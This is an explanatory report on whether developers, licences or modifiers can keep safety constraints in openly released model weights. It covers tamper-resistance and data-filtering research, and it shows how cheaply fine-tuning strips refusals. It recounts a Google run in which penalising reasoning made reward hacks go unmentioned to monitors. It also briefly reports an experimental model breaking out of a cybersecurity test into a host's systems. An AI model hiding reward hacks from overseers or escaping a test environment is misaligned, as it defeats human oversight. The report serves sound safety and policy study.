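# Who can apply training-time safety constraints to openly released AI models

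## What training-time constraints are and what publishing the weights changes

A training-time safety constraint is a measure that a developer applies while training an AI model, as opposed to a filter or monitor added when the model is in use. Examples include teaching a chatbot to decline requests for help with a weapon and leaving texts on dangerous pathogens out of its training data. A developer that relies on these measures assumes that no one else will train the model afterwards. This is a sound assumption only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone who downloads them can continue the training.

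Many developers now publish their models' weights. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and had downloadable weights, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

### How training sets the weights

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, has 3 trillion weights, usually called parameters. Publishing a model means publishing files that hold its weights.

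Training begins with pretraining. The model starts with random weights and predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safeguards for published models, cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers have trouble removing it afterwards. Anyone who downloads a pretrained model gets all of this knowledge without paying for the pretraining.

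Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of data picked for a purpose, such as sample conversations in which an assistant answers politely and declines certain requests. The procedure is the same whoever runs it. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, its July model. Anyone else with a copy of K3 and enough computing power could also have trained it further, for quite a different purpose.

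The computing power needed for fine-tuning used to be a real obstacle to modifying a released model, and for the largest models it still is. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this obstacle considerably. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices for each large one. If W is an original matrix with d rows and k columns, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number such as 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536, or one in 256. The machine must still hold the original weights, but it needs far less memory for the updates. People can share the small matrices as a compact file, separate from the model, or merge them permanently into its weights.

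Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, uses scores instead of sample answers. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code or another model. What the model learns depends heavily on what the grader can see and what it scores. A model that finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking, earns the same reward as one that solves it.

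### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", which Hall describes as an imprecise shorthand, since the developers seldom release the training data or the code. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines open-source models more strictly, as those whose code, parameters and training data are all freely available.

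The missing data and code matter a great deal to an outsider who wants to check what a developer did in training, but much less to someone who wants to change the model, because fine-tuning requires only the weights and some new data. The term "open-weight" also covers models with restrictive licences, which limit the permitted uses of the weights but don't prevent other uses once someone has downloaded them.

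### Constraints in the weights and constraints on the process

Some training-time constraints are held in the model's weights, so they apply in every unaltered copy without the cooperation of the person who receives it. For example, a model trained to refuse certain requests refuses them on any computer, and a model that was never trained on a body of virology literature lacks that knowledge. But later training changes those weights, so it can weaken or erase the constraints. How easily it does so depends on the constraint and on how the developer built it in.

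Other constraints are rules about how training is done, such as which behaviour a grader may reward, which data the staff may use, and which tests a model must pass before the next stage begins. These rules bind whoever runs the training, but they carry over to the next run only if the people in charge of it adopt them too, or if a contract or law obliges them to.

The two kinds overlap in practice. Data filtering, for instance, is a step in training, but its result is a property of the weights. If a developer filters pathogen research out of the pretraining data, the released model lacks that knowledge. The filtering does not carry over to later training, so anyone who modifies the model can train it on the texts the developer left out.

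### A worked example: penalties on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik, Tomek Korbak, Yoshua Bengio and many others, 2025) argues that overseers can search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warns that this opportunity may be fragile, and recommends that frontier developers consider how their development decisions affect it.

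One such decision is whether to penalise what the reasoning contains. Suppose a grader marks a model down whenever its reasoning mentions a plan to cheat on a test. The model can avoid the penalty equally well by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. Google therefore has a rule against penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained the rule in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* by describing a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

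*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the relevant passage of Google's safety report. Google's staff re-examined a small training run that wasn't used for any production model. During the run, hacking vocabulary became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning, which an overseer reading only the reasoning would miss, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% figure is a fair guide to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

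In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google took this as evidence that the penalty had caused the drop in mentions. That inference seems sound, though it rests on two runs. The comparison is weaker evidence about the cause of the 26% rise, since reward hacking can grow during training by reward whether or not anyone penalises the reasoning.

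Suppose someone downloads Kimi K3 and trains it by reward on a private collection of programming tasks. Google's rule doesn't cover them, because it applies only to Google's staff and Google's own training runs. The downloaded files contain no grader or reward, so the modifier has to supply both, and nothing in the files prevents them from using a grader that reads the model's reasoning and penalises what it finds there. They could do this without intending any harm. Google made the mistake by accident despite having a safety team and a policy on this point, and a small firm that passes a model's whole output to its grader could make it without having heard of the problem.

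The outcome would be the same if the downloaded model came from a developer that followed the same rule as Google. Such a model might reason openly about its shortcuts, a habit the rule had helped to preserve. The habit is stored in the weights, so the modifier receives it with the download. But a new training run can weaken it like any other constraint held in the weights, and Google's figures show how much damage one badly arranged run can do. The recommendation by Mikulik and co-authors has a similar gap, because it is addressed to frontier developers and most modifiers are not frontier developers.

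### What a closed provider can still do

A company that keeps its weights private can let customers fine-tune a model while keeping control of the training. The customer uploads data, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the tuned model through the company's application programming interface (API). The company can inspect the data before training starts, refuse the job, test the tuned model, monitor how customers use it, and close accounts. It can also set the grader, so that a rule like Google's applies to every customer's training run.

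This control is imperfect. Casper and colleagues point out that in several studies, researchers used such APIs to fine-tune safe models into behaving harmfully. But a provider that discovers such a failure can respond to it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training as only one layer of protection, alongside safeguards that operate while the model runs, monitoring after launch, enforcement against accounts, and a trusted access programme.

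Two OpenAI releases show how publishing a model's weights reduces the developer's control over it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, or withdraw the model. A developer can ship filters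 alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues say that anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off.

The same loss of control is a large part of why people want open weights. According to AISI, an organisation can run the model privately, adapt it to its own tasks, and build on it knowing that no provider will alter or retire it.

### The actors and what each controls

| Actor | What it controls | What lies beyond its reach |
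|---|---|---|
| Original developer: trains the model and releases the weights | Pretraining data, training methods, safeguards in the weights, licence terms, the decision to publish | Copies that others have already downloaded |
| Host: stores, distributes, tunes or runs models for others | What its own service offers, and which tuning jobs it accepts | Copies on private machines and on other hosts |
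| Modifier: changes a released model | The data, rewards and rules of all further training | What the model learned before release, except by training over it |
| Deployer: puts a model into a product or service | Filters, monitoring, and the tools and files the model can use | The behaviour of the same model elsewhere |
| User: sends requests to the model | The requests | The deployer's settings, unless the user runs a private copy |

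One person or organisation can fill several of these roles. Hugging Face is a host, but it has also been a deployer and user. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face ran a Chinese open-weight model to investigate. Hall reports that it had first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. A hobbyist who downloads a model, tunes it and runs it at home is modifier, deployer and user, and nobody else is in a position to object.

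Many parties may also modify a released model, one after another. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight supply chains in which models are repeatedly modified and redistributed, often across several jurisdictions, and note that this makes it harder to establish who is accountable for harm. Arguments about weights usually give the deployer too little attention. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety depends increasingly on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an AI agent receives and the isolated environment it works in. A deployer can set these up well or badly however strong the model's own safeguards are.

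### How capable open-weight models are now

Who can constrain open-weight models matters much more if the best of them are months behind closed models rather than years. In July 2026, AISI estimated that they trailed by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, compared with 6 to 10 months in its tests of models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the strongest closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older.

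AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models, and it warns against applying the estimate to other abilities or to the future. Two closed models had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and it was unclear whether open models would match them. Moonshot's K3, released soon afterwards, had not matched them when it was tested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

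The autumn releases came closer to closed models on general ability. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot had not yet released the weights but promised them by 4 November. Closed models kept improving too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open-weight model takes to reach a score that a closed model reached earlier. By 3 December, it put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's new Ergo 177 days behind. These figures and AISI's measure different things, but both put the lag in months. Outsiders will probably be able to retrain something comparable to today's strongest closed models within a year, whatever constraints closed developers place on those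 models.

### The competing answers

Proposals differ on who can make a training-time constraint hold. On one view, the original developer can, by building into the weights safeguards that later training cannot easily remove. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make such methods a national priority. Supporters of restrictive licences want the developer to bind modifiers through the licence terms. Others would place a legal duty on the modifier, who chooses the purpose of the further training. The law could instead hold the releasing developer responsible, since that developer alone decided to release weights that cannot be recalled. A more practical approach relies on the hosts that store and tune models, and on registries that record which model each one was derived from. Some would leave modification unrestricted,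 arguing that restrictions burden legitimate users while determined wrongdoers find capable models elsewhere.

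## The case for building constraints into the weights

The original developer works on a model before anyone else can, and every later copy derives from the file the developer publishes. If the developer could build in a safeguard that survived further training, it would have to do so only once. It would not need to identify the people who modify the model, monitor them or sue them in a foreign court, and the safeguard would work as well in a stolen copy as in a licensed one.

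Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, reached this position by considering the alternatives. Export controls on chips can slow pretraining but do little about fine-tuning, which needs far less hardware. Licences work on people who respect them or who live where a court will enforce them. Restricted access works until someone leaks the weights, as happened with Llama, which Meta had given only to approved applicants. They concluded that developers should expect the weights to reach everybody eventually and should make them as harmless as they can. They proposed this as a last layer of defence, in addition to the others.

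Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard built into the weights, so the practical aim is to make harmful tuning expensive. Ideally, it would cost more than training a model from scratch, because the released model would then give someone with a harmful purpose no advantage. Ordinary refusal training falls far short of that. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, with ten training examples and less than $0.20 in tuning fees. Pretraining a frontier model costs many millions of dollars, so a method could fall well short of the ideal and still be a large improvement.

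The case also covers modifiers who mean no harm. Wang and colleagues point to studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork may therefore make the model less safe without noticing. A durable constraint would protect that firm without any effort on its part.

### Why the developer must act before release

Researchers usually group defences against harmful fine-tuning by when they are applied. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the alignment, fine-tuning and post-fine-tuning stages. Alignment here means the original developer's safety training, so alignment-stage defences harden a model before anyone else tunes it.

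Fine-tuning-stage defences work during the modifier's training run. Examples in *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, include screening the training data, mixing in safety examples at intervals, and freezing some of the model's layers. A company that tunes its closed model for customers can apply all of these. Once the weights are public, an honest modifier may still use these defences, but the developer can't require it.

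Post-fine-tuning defences try to repair a model after harmful tuning. According to *Surgery* (2026), they do so by perturbing its weights or internal representations. *Antibody* (2026) cites the service provider's greater control over the models it releases as an advantage of this approach. But a provider can repair only a model it holds, and the developer of an open-weight model never receives the copies that others tune.

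Open-weight developers can therefore rely only on what they do before release. This includes the alignment-stage methods and anything done during pretraining. The survey's three stages leave out pretraining, where most of the recent progress has been made.

### Training against simulated tampering

The best-known alignment-stage method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024). In TAR, the developer repeatedly attacks its own model by fine-tuning it, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.

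Training of any kind works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants. TAR looks for the weights that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $A$ for a collection of simulated attacks. Each attack is a short fine-tuning run that turns $\theta$ into altered weights, written $\text{attack}(\theta)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks drawn from $A$. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the altered model is still safe, as measured on $D_{\text{TR}}$, a set of texts about the restricted subject. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the unattacked model still performs well on $D_{\text{retain}}$, a set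 of ordinary texts. It is the usual prediction error plus the squared distance between the model's internal activations and those it had at the start of training. $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set how much each loss counts.

TAR starts from a model that already has a conventional safeguard. In the inner loop, it fine-tunes a copy on harmful text for 64 steps, as a hostile modifier would. In the outer loop, it measures $L_{\text{TR}}$ on the damaged copy, calculates which changes to the copy's weights would reduce that loss, and applies those changes to the original. This calculation is approximate. It treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, because tracing how every original weight influenced all 64 steps would take far too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 outer steps when they restricted knowledge.

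The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. They then maximised the attacked model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its guesses over possible next tokens. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker for the whole run.

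They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). WMDP is a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is closely related to weapons work but not hazardous itself. Random guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions, and the last column is an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks. RMU, a widely used unlearning method, scrambles a finished model's internal response to an unwanted subject.

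| Safeguard | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

RMU looked nearly as good as TAR before tampering, but almost all the knowledge returned afterward. TAR also withstood attacks in chemical security and cybersecurity, where accuracy after the attacks averaged 27.1% and 28.6%, respectively. However, TAR reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points over the three subjects, a loss that a developer competing for users would hesitate to accept.

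TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, against 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 with TAR.

Training-time constraints may also fail against attacks the developer did not anticipate. TAR's resistance varied against kinds of attack not used in its training, though Tamirisa and colleagues thought later work could fix this weakness. *Antibody* raises the same doubt about its own flexibility. Post-training defences have generally done worse in independent tests than in their inventors' own, and Casper and colleagues report that the best of them withstood several hundred steps of fine-tuning in such tests.

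### Models that break when tuned for harm

Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models before TAR existed. They wanted a released model to remain easy to adapt to desired tasks, while the modifier would need more data or computing to teach it a harmful one. They called this task blocking, and despite the proposal's name, the model does not destroy itself. Their algorithm, like TAR, simulated the modifier's fine-tuning during training. In a small test, they largely prevented a small BERT-style language model from learning to identify people's gender from text, without harming its ability to classify their professions.

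Wang and colleagues took the name more literally. Their method, SEAM, tries to arrange the weights so that harmful tuning wrecks the model's general ability. It relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on a set of harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on a set of harmless ones. SEAM adds the term

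$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

where the cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. Minimising the term pushes them apart. A modifier who then trains on harmful data moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. To a first approximation this changes the loss on harmless tasks by $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$, which is positive when the two gradients oppose each other. Each step towards the harmful goal therefore makes the model worse at everything else.

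A brief attack might succeed before the damage added up, so SEAM also lengthens the road. The full loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\text{sd}}(\theta)$$

The unlearning term $L_{\text{ul}}$ is the negative of the prediction loss on harmful answers, so reducing it makes the model worse at producing them. Someone modifying the model to produce those answers then needs more training steps. The term $L_{\text{up}}$ is the prediction loss on refusals of the same harmful requests, and it keeps the model coherent. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms, and Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.01. Their default model was Llama-2-7B, which they trained for 500 steps on about 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples, far less training than pretraining requires.

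In the reported tests, light attacks left the protected models with minimal harmfulness scores, while heavy attacks made them useless. The models could still learn legitimate tasks. This approach is attractive because other post-training defences tend to fail once the attacker trains harder.

The deterrent is weaker than the name suggests, though, because only the tuned copy breaks. The modifier still has the original download and has lost only one training run. The trap also depends on the developer's guess about what harmful training data will look like. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* similarly predicts that defences built on simulated harmful data, including TAR, will work best against attacks that use harmful data, since those are the attacks simulated in training.

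### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR and SEAM both start from a model that already knows the dangerous material, whereas data filtering keeps that material out of pretraining. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that no downstream user can reactivate a capability the model never learned. Someone modifying the model would have to teach it the capability, which requires suitable texts as well as computing power.

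*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) reports the most thorough test of this idea. The researchers pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with texts on the kind of biology that WMDP covers and some without, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge.

The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues has two stages. The first is a text search for key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on worrying biology. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The rest could go on to the second stage, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology. Because this classifier processed so few documents, it used only 0.83% as much computing as training the main model.

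Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and more specialised material. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the general documents and 9.36% of the specialised ones. The "weak" filter treated the general text the same way, but specialised documents that the word list caught were rechecked with the classifier, and 4.96% of the specialised documents were removed. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of their remaining text.

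For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method redirects the model's internal activations on harmful text so that they no longer resemble the originals. The researchers also combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against it. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute, was delicate to run and had done poorly in earlier independent tests.

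A model that knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. There was no apparent net loss in general performance on tests of common sense, reading, and school and university subjects outside biology.

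The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as long as the post-training defences. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the restricted biology. This is probably the study's most useful result for the firm with its own paperwork to process.

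### What Deep Ignorance leaves open

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. It is uncertain how much this matters. If the modifier can find the right paper, the model may add little to reading it. Filtering may also make a model worse at research, since human experts search better than novices, but Casper and colleagues note that nobody has properly tested this.

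O'Brien and colleagues also tried to plant false beliefs in the filtered models, rather than just keep them ignorant. They had another model rewrite the biology papers with false content and mixed the results into the training data. The attempt failed and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology taught them how to handle the questions.

They also acknowledge other limits. Their models handled only text, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of the same size. The questions tested a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and a stronger attack than theirs may exist. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone able to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think an attacker's main obstacle is more likely to be the data. The WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection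 might be even harder to assemble.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in computing, taking 305 million tokens as the point of recovery and assuming a suitable dataset is already available. Their own experiments used models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters, which made the models worse at viral proteins but left their other abilities almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored the largest model's performance for $47 to $79.

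The data missing from these models are sequences, which the experimenters already had. The result is therefore strongest as evidence against filtering where the removed material is public and easy to recognise. O'Brien and colleagues' argument about the difficulty of obtaining data still has force where the useful material is scattered, secret or hard to judge without expertise. In both cases, the cost of computing alone is not a barrier to anyone.

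### Filtering as models grow

The experiments published in 2026 use models no larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance*. They compare models of different sizes, which gives some idea of how the method might work on larger ones.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They tested removing individual tokens from the training data as well as whole documents, since a page about something else may contain two sentences of medicine. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model on medical text with 1/7,000 of the training computation, and the document-filtered model with about 1/30.

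In their experiments, document filtering was less resistant to tuning than in those of O'Brien and colleagues. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models, which they had trained on the same amount of data at every size. It is too early to say which trend a frontier model would follow.

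Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and then, once every 50 training steps, used some of them to change the weights so that the model became worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, restoring the model's performance on medical papers took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold gain, up from threefold in their smallest model, but it is still only roughly 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. These counts aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the subject, the filter and the definition of recovery all differ.

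Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They suspect that implementation details matter, but developers rarely publish how much they removed or how. They interpret the evidence as showing that removing an entire field of science works better than removing a niche topic. Filtering is even harder for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists data curation among the research topics needed to make open-weight models safer.

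### Knowledge in removable parts

A filter that screens for dangerous text will make mistakes at web scale. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was tuned to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The paper proposes instead to let the model learn the hazardous material in a part of the network that the developer later deletes.

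The developer reserves some of the units in each layer for the target subject. When a training text carries the target label, only the reserved units change. When a text carries a safe label, the developer switches those units off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with no clear label can change any unit, but in practice what the model learns from unlabelled target material mostly ends up in the reserved units too. This makes the method tolerant of labelling errors. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

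Shilov and colleagues tried this on a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The method kept more general knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of biology knowledge, but used 6% more computing. Relearning the biology took 92 million tokens, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each sensitive subject its own module, so that one training run yields many versions of a model. A developer could publish the version without virology and keep the complete one for approved laboratories. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data. However, the test of durability was mild, using only about half a million tokens of tuning,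 and Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped modifier could partially recover the removed knowledge.

Both methods shape pretraining from the beginning, so the developer must plan ahead. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finished mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of each layer into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The method adds new experts, trains the hazardous knowledge into them while it fades from the old ones, and then removes the new experts. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, this lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and changed general knowledge by less than 3 points.

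Jin and colleagues also report that the removal lasts. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for RMU. But their procedure runs this fine-tuning with the extra experts attached and cuts them out afterwards. That suits a developer finishing its own model, but someone modifying the published file would start with the experts already gone, and the result doesn't show how well the removal would hold in that case.

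### Which constraints the weights can carry

Filtering and removable modules restrict knowledge, so they suit dangers that depend on precise facts found in a small share of the training text. They do much less about dispositions such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, which were trained on text filtered for toxicity, and found them no more consistently resistant to tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model needs no special knowledge to be toxic, which leaves little for a filter to remove. The developer can still train a filtered model to refuse. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did, though models trained on document-filtered text were harder to teach which questions to refuse.

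TAR and SEAM can in principle protect behaviour as well as suppress knowledge, because the developer chooses how to define the loss. There is less evidence that this works for behaviour, and TAR's results on refusals show that suppressing knowledge has been much easier.

None of these methods yet limits which training objective a modifier chooses. For example, they could not enforce Google's rule against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving documents out of the training data would not stop a modifier from imposing such a penalty, and there is no module to remove because the modifier supplies the grader.

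Simulated tampering comes closer. A developer could add training runs that penalise the model's reasoning to the attacks TAR simulates, and define $L_{\text{TR}}$ to be low if the model still mentioned its shortcuts afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated only training on sample answers, and repeating a realistic run of training by reward hundreds of times would take far more compute. Even if this worked, the modifier could still apply the penalty, and the developer would only have made the model less likely to stop mentioning its shortcuts as a result.

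A self-destructing model could go further and make the forbidden kind of training fail. Wang and colleagues mention Token Buncher, which does this for harmful reinforcement learning. The goal of that training is itself harmful, which gives the developer something to train against. But a modifier who penalises reasoning may be using ordinary programming tasks, and most of what the model learns from them will be what any legitimate customer wants it to learn. A defence sensitive enough to detect the penalty would probably also make training fail for many of those customers.

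## The case for binding modifiers by licence

A developer can use a licence to forbid what it cannot prevent through the weights. For example, it could forbid people from training away the model's refusals or penalising what the model writes in its reasoning. It could also require them to test the model again after tuning it. These conditions take very little effort to write, and the developer can change them for its next model without retraining anything.

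*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) made an early case for licences of this kind. Various organisations had already published ethical guidelines for AI, but Contractor and colleagues wanted conditions of use that a court could enforce, and they wanted people to keep sharing code and models. Such licences are called Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL.

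The case is strongest for law-abiding businesses. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), advises that for many organisations the licence is the first legal issue with an open-weight model, ahead of copyright and regulation. A company whose lawyers read the terms before anyone deploys the model will probably follow them. Companies like this will cause some of the accidental damage to safeguards, and a licence that requires them to retest the model can prevent that damage even if criminals ignore it.

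### How a condition reaches the next modifier

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, show how a licence can bind modifiers. Anyone may use, copy, modify and distribute the model if they follow the terms, which prohibit illegal uses and those listed in Google's Prohibited Use Policy. Anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative model must include these restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreement with the recipient, and must supply a copy of Google's terms. If a user breaches the agreement, Google may terminate it, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives.

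Suppose a software firm tunes Gemma for legal work and sells the result to a bank, which tunes it again. The firm has promised Google that it will respect the restrictions, and the bank has made the same promise to the firm. Google also treats use of the model as acceptance of its terms, whoever supplied the copy, so on paper the bank has a direct agreement with Google. The terms also cover a new model trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly, because Google counts it as a derivative.

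| Licence | Limits on use | Duties when passing the model on |
|---|---|---|
| RAIL family | A list of forbidden uses, which varies by version | Apply the same limits to derivative models |
| Llama 4 | Meta's acceptable use policy | Include Meta's notice and begin a derivative model's name with "Llama" |
| Gemma before Gemma 4 | Google's Prohibited Use Policy | Write the limits into the next agreement and supply a copy of the terms |
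| Apache 2.0 | None | Keep the notices |
| MIT | None | Keep the copyright and permission notice |

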